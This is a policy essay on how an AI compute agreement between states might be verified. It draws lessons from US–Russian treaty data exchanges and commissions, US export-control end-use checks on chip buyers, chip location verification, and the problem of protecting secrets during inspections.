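Russia replied to the 45 states in two days, so a shorter deadline would not have produced a better answer. An AI compute agreement should focus more on what a clarification request asks for. The four questions to Russia were about what it had done and planned to do, so almost any long document could pass as a reply. For the unlisted building with the new substation, a request could ask for the owner's name, a year of electricity bills and the serial numbers of the machines inside. The verification body's staff could check that each item was there, and if one were missing, the state would not have met the deadline. A government could forge the papers, but inspectors could compare its invoices with the sellers' copies.

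The United States and China would almost certainly respond to each other's questions with questions of their own. An agreement could hardly forbid this, since both sides need the right to ask. But it could specify that a counter-question does not extend the deadline for the original answer, and it could require the two cases to be handled separately, so that neither side could offer an answer in exchange for the other dropping its question.

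A standing team is better placed than governments writing letters to compare a state's tenth explanation with its first, and to keep a case open after the ministers who raised it have left office. A technician's question about a serial number is also a much smaller diplomatic event than a note from 45 governments. But the comparison between Syria and Russia may overstate how well a team would work elsewhere. Syria was a weak state at war, and the Security Council had ordered it to give up its chemical weapons. Russia has a veto on the Council and denies that it has anything to declare. The United States and China are more like Russia, and either could stop a team's inquiry into a military data center by refusing a visa, as Syria did.

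A team also could not wait ten years for a more helpful government, because the evidence in a data center would not last as long as Syria's bombs did. Operators could give the team encrypted copies of their logs every week and hand over the key if a question later arose. A state that refused to release the key would be withholding a specific record from a known week, and could not hide the refusal in 235 pages.

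## Data exchanges and commissions in US–Russian arms treaties

Under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side declared its weapons to the other, checked the other's figures, and decided for itself whether to believe the explanations it received. If it did not believe them, it could raise the matter again in a private commission or leave the treaty. Neither side could appeal to a wider membership, whereas a government that doubts another's chemical weapons declaration can take the matter to 192 other states. A compute agreement between the United States and China would probably start with a similar two-party arrangement, since Washington opposes new international bodies.

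The last of these treaties was New START, which took effect on February 5, 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. On February 3, 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, the two governments agreed to extend it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

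### What each side reported

Within 45 days after New START took effect, each government sent the other a database of its strategic weapons, listing the numbers, types and technical characteristics of those at each base. They had already exchanged site diagrams, and they updated the whole database every six months. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could check against the database, much as they could check a chip's serial number against a register.

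Between updates, the two sides sent each other 43 types of notification. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, its government had five days to report the change. A government also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite. These messages went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the governments had set up in the two capitals for such messages. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, the two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications by April 7, 2022, an average of almost six a day over eleven years.

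New START's warhead figures were more informative than those under START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced. START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, even if some carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, as the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Satellites cannot see inside a missile's nose, so inspectors had to check the warheads in person.

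Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

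This was a small sample, but it made cheating risky. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten missiles chosen at random would include at least one of them about 65 percent of the time, and fifty chosen over five years would include one more than 99 percent of the time. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Together they had carried out 328 when the pandemic stopped inspections in spring 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

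Inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites, so the two sides relied on satellites to monitor them. Article X barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them, except with weather shelters and ordinary covers at missile bases.

Under Article VII of New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic arms, either government could publish the overall totals for both sides and data about its own weapons. Neither could release anything else it had learned from the other side unless both agreed.

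### A commission without a judge

The two sides used the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) to discuss problems. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who brought diplomats, military officers and technical experts. The commission normally met twice a year, and either side could ask for a session or put a question on the agenda. Its proceedings were confidential unless both governments agreed otherwise. It had no neutral chair and took no votes, so a question closed only when both sides were satisfied or one of them dropped it.

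The BCC followed a pattern dating from 1972, when the two countries created a Standing Consultative Commission for their first arms control agreements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, had a Special Verification Commission. Under the treaty, the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. START I had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and its own data exchanges.

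The commissions could do useful detailed work. The BCC could change technical parts of New START's Protocol without new ratification, provided that the changes did not affect substantive rights. In February 2012 it agreed on how each side would demonstrate the equipment for playing back flight data recorded during missile tests. The text, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, referred any remaining "ambiguities and unresolved questions" back to the commission.

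The duty to explain was weaker. Article VIII required a government to take measures, such as giving information in advance, when it decided that its own actions might "lead to ambiguous situations". If it saw nothing ambiguous in its conduct, it had no duty under this article, and the other side had to raise the matter in the BCC. A side could also go to the BCC if it thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon. But according to the American analysis of the treaty, the other side did not have to delay deploying the weapon during the discussions.

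### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors defending the whole country. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

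The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The building did not fit this explanation, because it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars and pointed toward the horizon, where incoming missiles would appear. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, received the same answer, and by 1985 had publicly declared the radar a violation. The Soviet government replied that American radars in Greenland and Britain also broke the treaty.

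In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar station, and it stopped construction that autumn. The United States still insisted that the radar be dismantled and refused to conclude START until it was. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the ABM Treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about it.

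Later Soviet accounts suggest that the site was chosen to save money, since building on permafrost at a legal site on the far northern coast would have cost much more. The Americans were therefore right that the Soviets had put an early-warning radar in a forbidden place, but those who saw it as part of a secret nationwide missile defense were probably wrong.

### The 9M729 missile

The United States first raised suspicions about a new Russian cruise missile privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014. It did not name the missile in public, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia denied the violation and complained that it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. The Special Verification Commission, which had not met for years, discussed the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve it.

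Shortly before the second meeting, an American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was below 500 kilometers. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested it well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and to shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so each test could look legal by itself.

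In January 2019 the Russian military displayed the missile's container and launcher near Moscow. Officers said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers, 10 kilometers shorter than an older missile's because its warhead was heavier. The United States and most of its allies did not attend. Washington said nobody could determine a missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy all the missiles and their launchers.

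The American objection was sound, because inspectors would at least have needed to measure the fuel tank and examine the engine, and the display Russia designed included neither. But the demand for destruction also left Russia with no test it could pass. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, which, if true, means the Russian explanation was false.

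Russia had also asked questions, mainly about American missile defense launchers in Romania, which it said could also fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. Russia's question had deserved a serious answer, though the test does not prove that the launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

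### The converted bombers and submarines

Under New START, the United States did not satisfy Russia that it had cut its launchers and bombers to 800 by February 2018. To reach that number, it converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines. Russia objected that it could not confirm that either the bombers or the tubes were now incapable of nuclear use. If these 97 bombers and tubes still counted, the American total would have been 897.

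Russia even wrote to the US Congress about the US conversions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*. The United States insisted that it had followed the rules, and the Federation points out that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. Both governments had a point, because a conversion had to make the weapon incapable of nuclear use in a way the other side could confirm, but a launch tube can be unusable and still be repairable.

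The treaty dealt with this by allowing repeated inspections. Each side exhibited the first converted weapon of a type, and inspectors could later check that nobody had changed the others back. This arrangement depended on continued inspections, which stopped in 2020. The two sides were still arguing about the conversions in 2023, when Russia cited them among its reasons for suspending the treaty.

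### From a missed meeting to no treaty

The United States and Russia had agreed to stop inspections because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States wanted to restart them, but Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, under a provision meant for exceptional cases. It argued that Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors from traveling. Russia agreed to a BCC meeting in November but then backed out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

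On January 31, 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was in noncompliance because it had refused inspections and a meeting about American concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Says Russia Has Violated Nuclear-Arms Treaty by Blocking Inspections* (2023). The department reported only a concern about the 1,550-warhead limit. According to Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, it thought Russia had probably stayed below the limit at the end of 2022, but warned that it could not adequately verify this without inspections. The department did not treat Russia's refusal of inspections as proof of extra warheads, and so avoided the mistake made over Iraq.

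The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, replied that responsibility lay "entirely with Washington" and that arms control could not progress while the United States sought Russia's strategic defeat. On February 21 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension.

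The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It withheld its half-yearly data, notifications and missile test data, and suspended inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. This deprived Russia of the benefits of a treaty it was not observing, but it gave Washington no new information. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024, which was less confident than its assessment two years earlier.

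New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for a time, but the Trump administration did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and insisted on a new agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. If the deal existed, little came of it. In an August article on the six months since expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue. In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) reported that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had neither formal arms control treaties nor unwritten understandings.

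Several Cold War agreements remain in force, such as one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they do not limit arsenals. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent talks on October 20, a day after President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi. Peskov also wanted future talks to take account of British and French weapons.

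### Technical questions and expensive answers

Defenders of private commissions often say that they settle technical questions well, though not political ones. The agreement on flight data supports the claim about technical questions, as does an incident at the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where American inspectors were stationed under the INF Treaty. In March 1990 the factory sent out three missiles before the Americans could X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how to use the scanner. They soon agreed on the procedure. Other successes remain hidden because the commissions work in private and governments have little reason to announce that they have cleared up a misunderstanding, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

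But the three big disputes do not fit the theory well. Whether a missile tube still works is as technical a question as any, and five years of argument did not settle it. Engineers can estimate a missile's range. At Krasnoyarsk, the Americans needed little more than a map and the direction the radar was facing.

Whether a dispute was settled seems to have depended more on what the parties would have had to give up. Agreeing on a format for flight data required little of either side. An honest answer would have required the Soviet Union to give up a nearly finished radar and Russia to give up a new missile, and satisfying Russia about the conversions might have obliged the United States to redo many of them. Moscow gave up the radar when it had become an obstacle to START, which it wanted more. By 2019 neither side valued the INF Treaty enough to make a comparable concession. American officials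 were complaining that the treaty did not bind China, which had built large numbers of missiles of the kind it banned.

Confidentiality lets a government correct an error without humiliation and lets the accuser reveal some of what it knows. But the allies who must support a response cannot judge evidence they have not seen. NATO as a whole did not declare Russia in violation of the INF Treaty until December 2018, more than four years after the United States accused it. An AI agreement could keep the content of a dispute secret and still let either party publicly report that a question had gone unanswered for, say, 90 days.

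### What a US–China compute agreement would inherit

New START's database, unique identifiers and regular updates would carry over fairly easily to a compute agreement. The notifications would need a different form, because New START covered at most a few thousand objects and a compute agreement would cover millions. If a country had 5 million AI chips and 2 percent failed each year, it would have 100,000 failures to report. That is nearly 50 times as many events as the United States and Russia together reported in an average year under New START. Operators would have to send automatic daily files instead of individual notices.

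New START's fixed quota of inspections is also worth copying. Neither government had to accuse the other of anything to use one of its 18 annual visits, which is probably why the treaty produced 328 inspections while the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection has never been used. But limiting visits to declared sites would be dangerous in a compute agreement, because a small data center is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The agreement would need a second, smaller quota for undeclared sites.

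Disputes over flights and visas can easily stop visiting inspectors, as Russia's refusal of inspections in 2022 showed. Resident inspectors are less vulnerable. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for about 21 years, first under the INF Treaty and then under START I until it expired in December 2009. If a few dozen inspectors lived near the largest data centers in each country, they would be much harder to keep out without openly breaching the agreement.

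The drafters could also improve on Articles V and VIII of New START. Instead of letting each government decide when its conduct is ambiguous, they could list events that a government must always explain in advance, such as a new power connection above 10 megawatts for a building that houses computers. They could also count any new type of chip as an AI chip until both sides agree that it is not one. Under a rule like New START's, a country could install hundreds of thousands of a new accelerator while the commission discussed whether the agreement covered it.

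China would bring less experience to such a commission than Russia did, and perhaps less interest. It has declined to join nuclear limits, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. A compute commission's meetings could also be suspended over an unrelated dispute, so the duties to send data and admit inspectors should not depend on them.

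A country leaving an AI compute agreement could also start large training runs sooner than a country leaving New START could deploy more weapons. New START limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use, partly to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could deploy as soon as the treaty ended. Chips that answer chatbot questions under an AI agreement are such a reserve, because they could be switched to training. The day after the agreement ended, a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A longer notice period, with inspectors staying until the last day, would at least prevent either side from starting early.

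## Export-control checks that penalize an unverified buyer

Under New START, a government that doubted an explanation could withhold little besides its own data and inspections. American export officials have more power over foreign companies that buy controlled goods, because they can hold up the next shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, sends officers to see what buyers have done with the goods. If the officers cannot confirm that a buyer is legitimate, BIS can restrict sales to it without proving wrongdoing. Since October 2022, BIS has also set a deadline for checks that a buyer's government is blocking, and has threatened to restrict sales to the buyer if the deadline is missed. China had blocked visits for two years, but within ten weeks of the new policy, 25 Chinese companies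 and institutes had passed a check.

### Visiting the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, officials find out before the goods leave whether the buyer exists and is suitable. In a post-shipment verification, they find out what became of the goods. Specialists choose cases from shipping records, license records and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the buyer, asks to see the goods and checks that the buyer is using them as intended. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the visits.

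American officials have no power to enter a company's premises abroad, so they need the buyer's consent and, in some countries, the government's as well. In China, the Ministry of Commerce controls the scheduling. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said the ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Half a day may be enough to inspect a machine tool, but it is hardly enough to account for a data center full of chips.

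Staff then give the check one of three ratings, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the license and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or nobody could find it. The IAEA's Board makes a similar distinction when it finds that it cannot verify a state's compliance but does not find that the state diverted anything.

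### Listed without proof

BIS has kept an Unverified List since June 2002, according to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*. The legal criteria are in section 744.15 of the export regulations, which the government's online edition reproduces in eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*. BIS may list a foreign company or person if it cannot complete a check satisfactorily "for reasons outside of the U.S. Government's control". The section gives three examples:

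- The buyer cannot show what happened to the goods.
- Officials cannot locate the buyer or confirm that it is genuine.
- The host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

The condition about American control is a useful protection, because BIS should not list a company when a BIS officer failed to turn up. An AI agreement could copy this condition.

Listing does not mean that BIS has evidence of diversion. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the agency acknowledges that it may not have enough information to put such a company on the stricter Entity List. The two lists differ in what officials must know and in how hard it is to get off:

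| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for listing | BIS could not complete a check | "Specific and articulable facts" pointing to activities against US security or foreign policy, or a significant risk of them |
| Who adds a company | BIS | A committee of several departments, by majority |
| Main effect | No license exceptions, and a signed statement before license-free sales | A license for the goods that the entry specifies, which officials often refuse |
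| Usual way off | A completed check | A unanimous vote of the committee |

Exporters can normally ship some controlled goods without applying for a license, under exceptions in the regulations, but these exceptions don't apply to sales to a company on the Unverified List. For goods that need no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the company naming the end use, the end user and the country of final destination. The company must also promise not to pass the goods to anyone the regulations prohibit, and agree to provide its records and cooperate with checks on any American-controlled item it has dealt in during the past five years. It can still buy, but each sale involves more paperwork, and some sellers will probably prefer other customers.

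This statement combines a purpose declaration with advance consent to inspection. A compute agreement could require the same from a data center operator that had failed to account for some of its chips, without accusing it of using them for a banned run.

To get off the list, the company writes to BIS with evidence that it is legitimate, and BIS normally has to complete a check. If the company's government is blocking the check, BIS may accept another way of confirming the facts, though the regulation does not specify one. A senior BIS official makes the decision, and the company cannot appeal it within the agency. The regulation sets no deadline for the decision, so a company that has done everything it can may still have to wait.

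### Two deadlines of 60 days

Since 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had cited obstructing a check, for example by refusing access or providing false information, as conduct that could put a company on the Entity List. But a government that failed to answer BIS's requests faced few consequences. On October 7, 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum that set two deadlines.

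If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days of inaction, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). The committee still has to vote on the move. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended in early December.

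BIS changed the regulations the same day to make a host government's sustained refusal a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the restrictions increase regardless of whether the company or its government caused the failure.

BIS also added 31 Chinese names to the Unverified List that day and removed nine. The additions included the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), ShanghaiTech University and a vaccine producer in Wuhan. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, BIS did not publish which of the additions resulted from the Chinese government's refusal to cooperate. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company was listed because it had lost track of its equipment or because a ministry had not answered a letter.

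### China let the officers in and Russia did not

In December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese parties off its lists after successful checks. Axelrod told a Senate committee the following spring that officers had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months, after the Chinese government had scheduled none for over two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). In January 2024 another official put the total for the policy's first year at more than 130. BIS removed 27 more Chinese names in August 2023. Li (2023) recalls that China's commerce ministry had condemned earlier listings. Its foreign ministry, however, welcomed the removals and told reporters that the two sides could settle specific concerns through communication, according to Global Times.

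Axelrod had an interest in crediting his own policy. China's pandemic rules had also kept most foreign visitors out since 2020, which may explain part of the gap. But the first checks took place before China reopened its borders in January 2023, so the deadline probably made a difference.

Russia did not give in. BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List in December 2022 and had moved all the others by January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The same rule had worked on a country that still wanted American goods, but the United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. A listing therefore took little more from these companies, and their government had little reason to admit American officials.

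Cooperation did not protect Chinese companies from other penalties. In the same month that the 25 came off the lists, BIS moved YMTC and a maker of chip-production equipment to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to the checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). These listings were legitimate, since a company can account for every item it has bought and still work for the military, but they reduced what the Chinese government could expect to gain by letting officers in.

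### What the auditors found

The inspector general reported a combined 84 post-shipment checks in mainland China and Hong Kong in each of the fiscal years 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The 2023 fiscal year began six days before the new policy, so the increase that year fits Axelrod's account. The earlier numbers don't match his claim that China allowed no checks, probably because they include Hong Kong and some checks that BIS approved but never made.

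Over the five years there were 642 checks and about 9.3 million exports, or one check for every 14,600 exports. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so sensitive ones were checked more often than this ratio suggests. AI chips would also be easier to check, because one visit to a large data center could cover 100,000 of them.

BIS was less strict with itself than with foreign governments. Its specialists are supposed to submit unsatisfactory results for closure within 5 days and favorable ones within 10. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 unsatisfactory cases, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the internal watch list that subjects future license applications to extra scrutiny. The tracking software could not flag overdue cases, and managers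 learned of the backlog from the auditors.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. The staff of an AI agreement, who would have many more cases, could easily have the problem the auditors found. Their software should at least open a case and warn a supervisor when a state misses a deadline, or the deadline will have little effect.

CM Trade Law's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025) reported that in April 2025 BIS added 18 names to the Unverified List, five of them in China, and removed five, three of them Chinese. The threat of the Entity List was less convincing by the following year. In June 2026 The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported that the United States had added nobody to that list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Citing unnamed sources, it said officials were holding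 back more than 100 listings that the committee had already approved, including that of the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid provoking Beijing. A Chinese official who ignored a request for a check that summer could reasonably have doubted that the second deadline would have any effect.

### Licenses for AI chips

Exporting the most advanced AI chips to China requires a license. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 on condition that the United States receives 25 percent of the money. Officials consider these sales case by case. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

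BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a license to sell chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to Singapore or Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. An end-use check could not have closed this gap, because an officer visiting the data center would have found every chip where it was supposed to be.

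The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule aimed at such rentals, therefore requires a license for chips going to any overseas data center that will supply Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing power. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license or may lose access to future exports. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from this last requirement if certain reports are filed.

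The November rule also extends the idea of holding governments responsible for what they fail to prevent. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export system. None of these countries has agreed to account to the United States for its chips, but their governments now have a reason to investigate suspicious data centers.

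In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including the Super Micro co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion in servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. In a November 2025 case, the alleged route ran through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A front company can deceive an officer who visits the buyer named on the export papers, especially if it has filled its racks with dummy servers. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill the Senate passed in 2026 would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days.

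### Asking the chip where it is

Another way to counter dummy servers is to have the chips report their own location. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply after a 4-millisecond round trip, the chip is within about 400 kilometers. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometers away, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

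Each chip would have to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody could copy, or a computer near the server could answer in its place. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Hainan could not appear to be in Singapore. But a slow network can make a chip seem too far away even when it is where its owner says it is, so a late reply is only an anomaly that the owner should have to explain. The method also does not identify who is using the chip.

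The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been moved to unauthorized places. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as inspections, company attestations and pings, and did not require location tracking. The department could also waive some requirements, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

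The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But the company has since announced that cloud providers outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. That makes it harder to argue that tracking cannot work, though an owner might still be able to deceive software running on their own machines.

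The committee's text provides for "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that audits need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also objects that the department would have a year to introduce the requirement. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill, along with a bill that would block sales of more advanced Nvidia chips to China for at least 18 months and another on chip-making equipment. Eastland reports that the texts changed little in the negotiations, but Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

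### Using the method between states

The main lesson for a compute agreement is that buyers who cannot be verified can face immediate consequences. An agreement could likewise make further chip deliveries depend on satisfactory answers.

The two 60-day deadlines would be too long for a question about a training run, since a thousand H100s can finish a banned run in about a month. They would suit a question about missing chips better, because the chips still exist after a run ends.

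The second step also repeats the mistake that governments made over Iraq. If a company's government doesn't respond for 120 days, BIS can put the company on the same list as firms it accuses of helping to develop hypersonic weapons, even though it has learned nothing new about the company. A treaty could tighten the restrictions over time but list the state as a violator only once there was evidence of a violation.

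It is unfair to penalize a university because a ministry will not schedule a visit. The university cannot overrule the ministry, and the alternative route off the list depends on BIS's discretion. Yet this may partly explain why the policy worked in China, since companies that needed American equipment had good reason to press their government to allow the visits. An agreement between states would be fairer if it penalized the state that refused the visit, but then perhaps nobody inside the country would have the same motive to complain.

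BIS also asks the question, judges the answer and imposes the penalty. Few governments would accept that arrangement from a rival in a treaty. China has similar tools. In June 2026 its commerce ministry put ten American entities on its export control list, which bars them from receiving Chinese dual-use goods (Hsiao, 2026, *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*). In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. China announced broad new controls on rare earth minerals the following month, and in November the two governments suspended both measures as part of a trade truce. The American suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If either party to an AI agreement could cut off the other's supplies whenever it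 found an answer inadequate, a dispute about a few thousand chips could escalate in the same way.

The threat also weakens as the buyer finds other suppliers. BIS has no shipment to hold up when a Chinese data center runs on Chinese chips, and Nvidia's decision to stop selling H200s leaves it with fewer sales to hold up. The United States and its allies have more influence over chipmaking machines, because these need regular maintenance that suppliers can withhold long after the sale. The equipment bill before Congress would make companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. But withholding maintenance would give China another reason to build its own machines.

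## Explaining without giving up secrets

A state that has broken no rule may still refuse a clarification request because the answer is secret. Suppose a navy has declared that 300 H100s at one of its bases are training a small model, and power readings suggest that the chips are doing three times as much work as that job needs. In fact, the navy also uses them to simulate how its submarines sound underwater. The best proof would be the simulation's code and data, which would be valuable to a rival navy. Companies have a milder version of this problem, since the clearest evidence that a training run was legal is often code and data that competitors would want. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a way of checking that suits road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

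### A register is also a list of targets

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran had declared all three to the IAEA, and inspectors had visited them for years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which Iranian officials accused of paving the way for the attack. Western intelligence services had known about Natanz and Fordow before Iran declared them, so the declarations probably did not give the locations away. But a government deciding whether to register its data centers would notice that declaring these sites had not protected them.

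Declaring a large commercial data center gives up little secrecy, because satellites would find it anyway. But the navy's 300 chips draw only about 0.2 megawatts, and the register might be a rival's only way to learn where they are. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They also suggest research on data centers built into containers. Inspectors would check a container and set up monitoring, and the military could then move the container to an undisclosed place. It is unclear how monitoring could continue there without revealing the location, as timing signals like those proposed for tracking exported chips would.

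### Managed access

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, lets a state ask for managed access, which gives it a say in how inspectors work. The state can do this to keep sensitive nuclear know-how from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It can name the places concerned in its declaration, before anyone asks to visit. The arrangements must still let the agency do whatever is necessary to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity, and to resolve the question that led to the visit.

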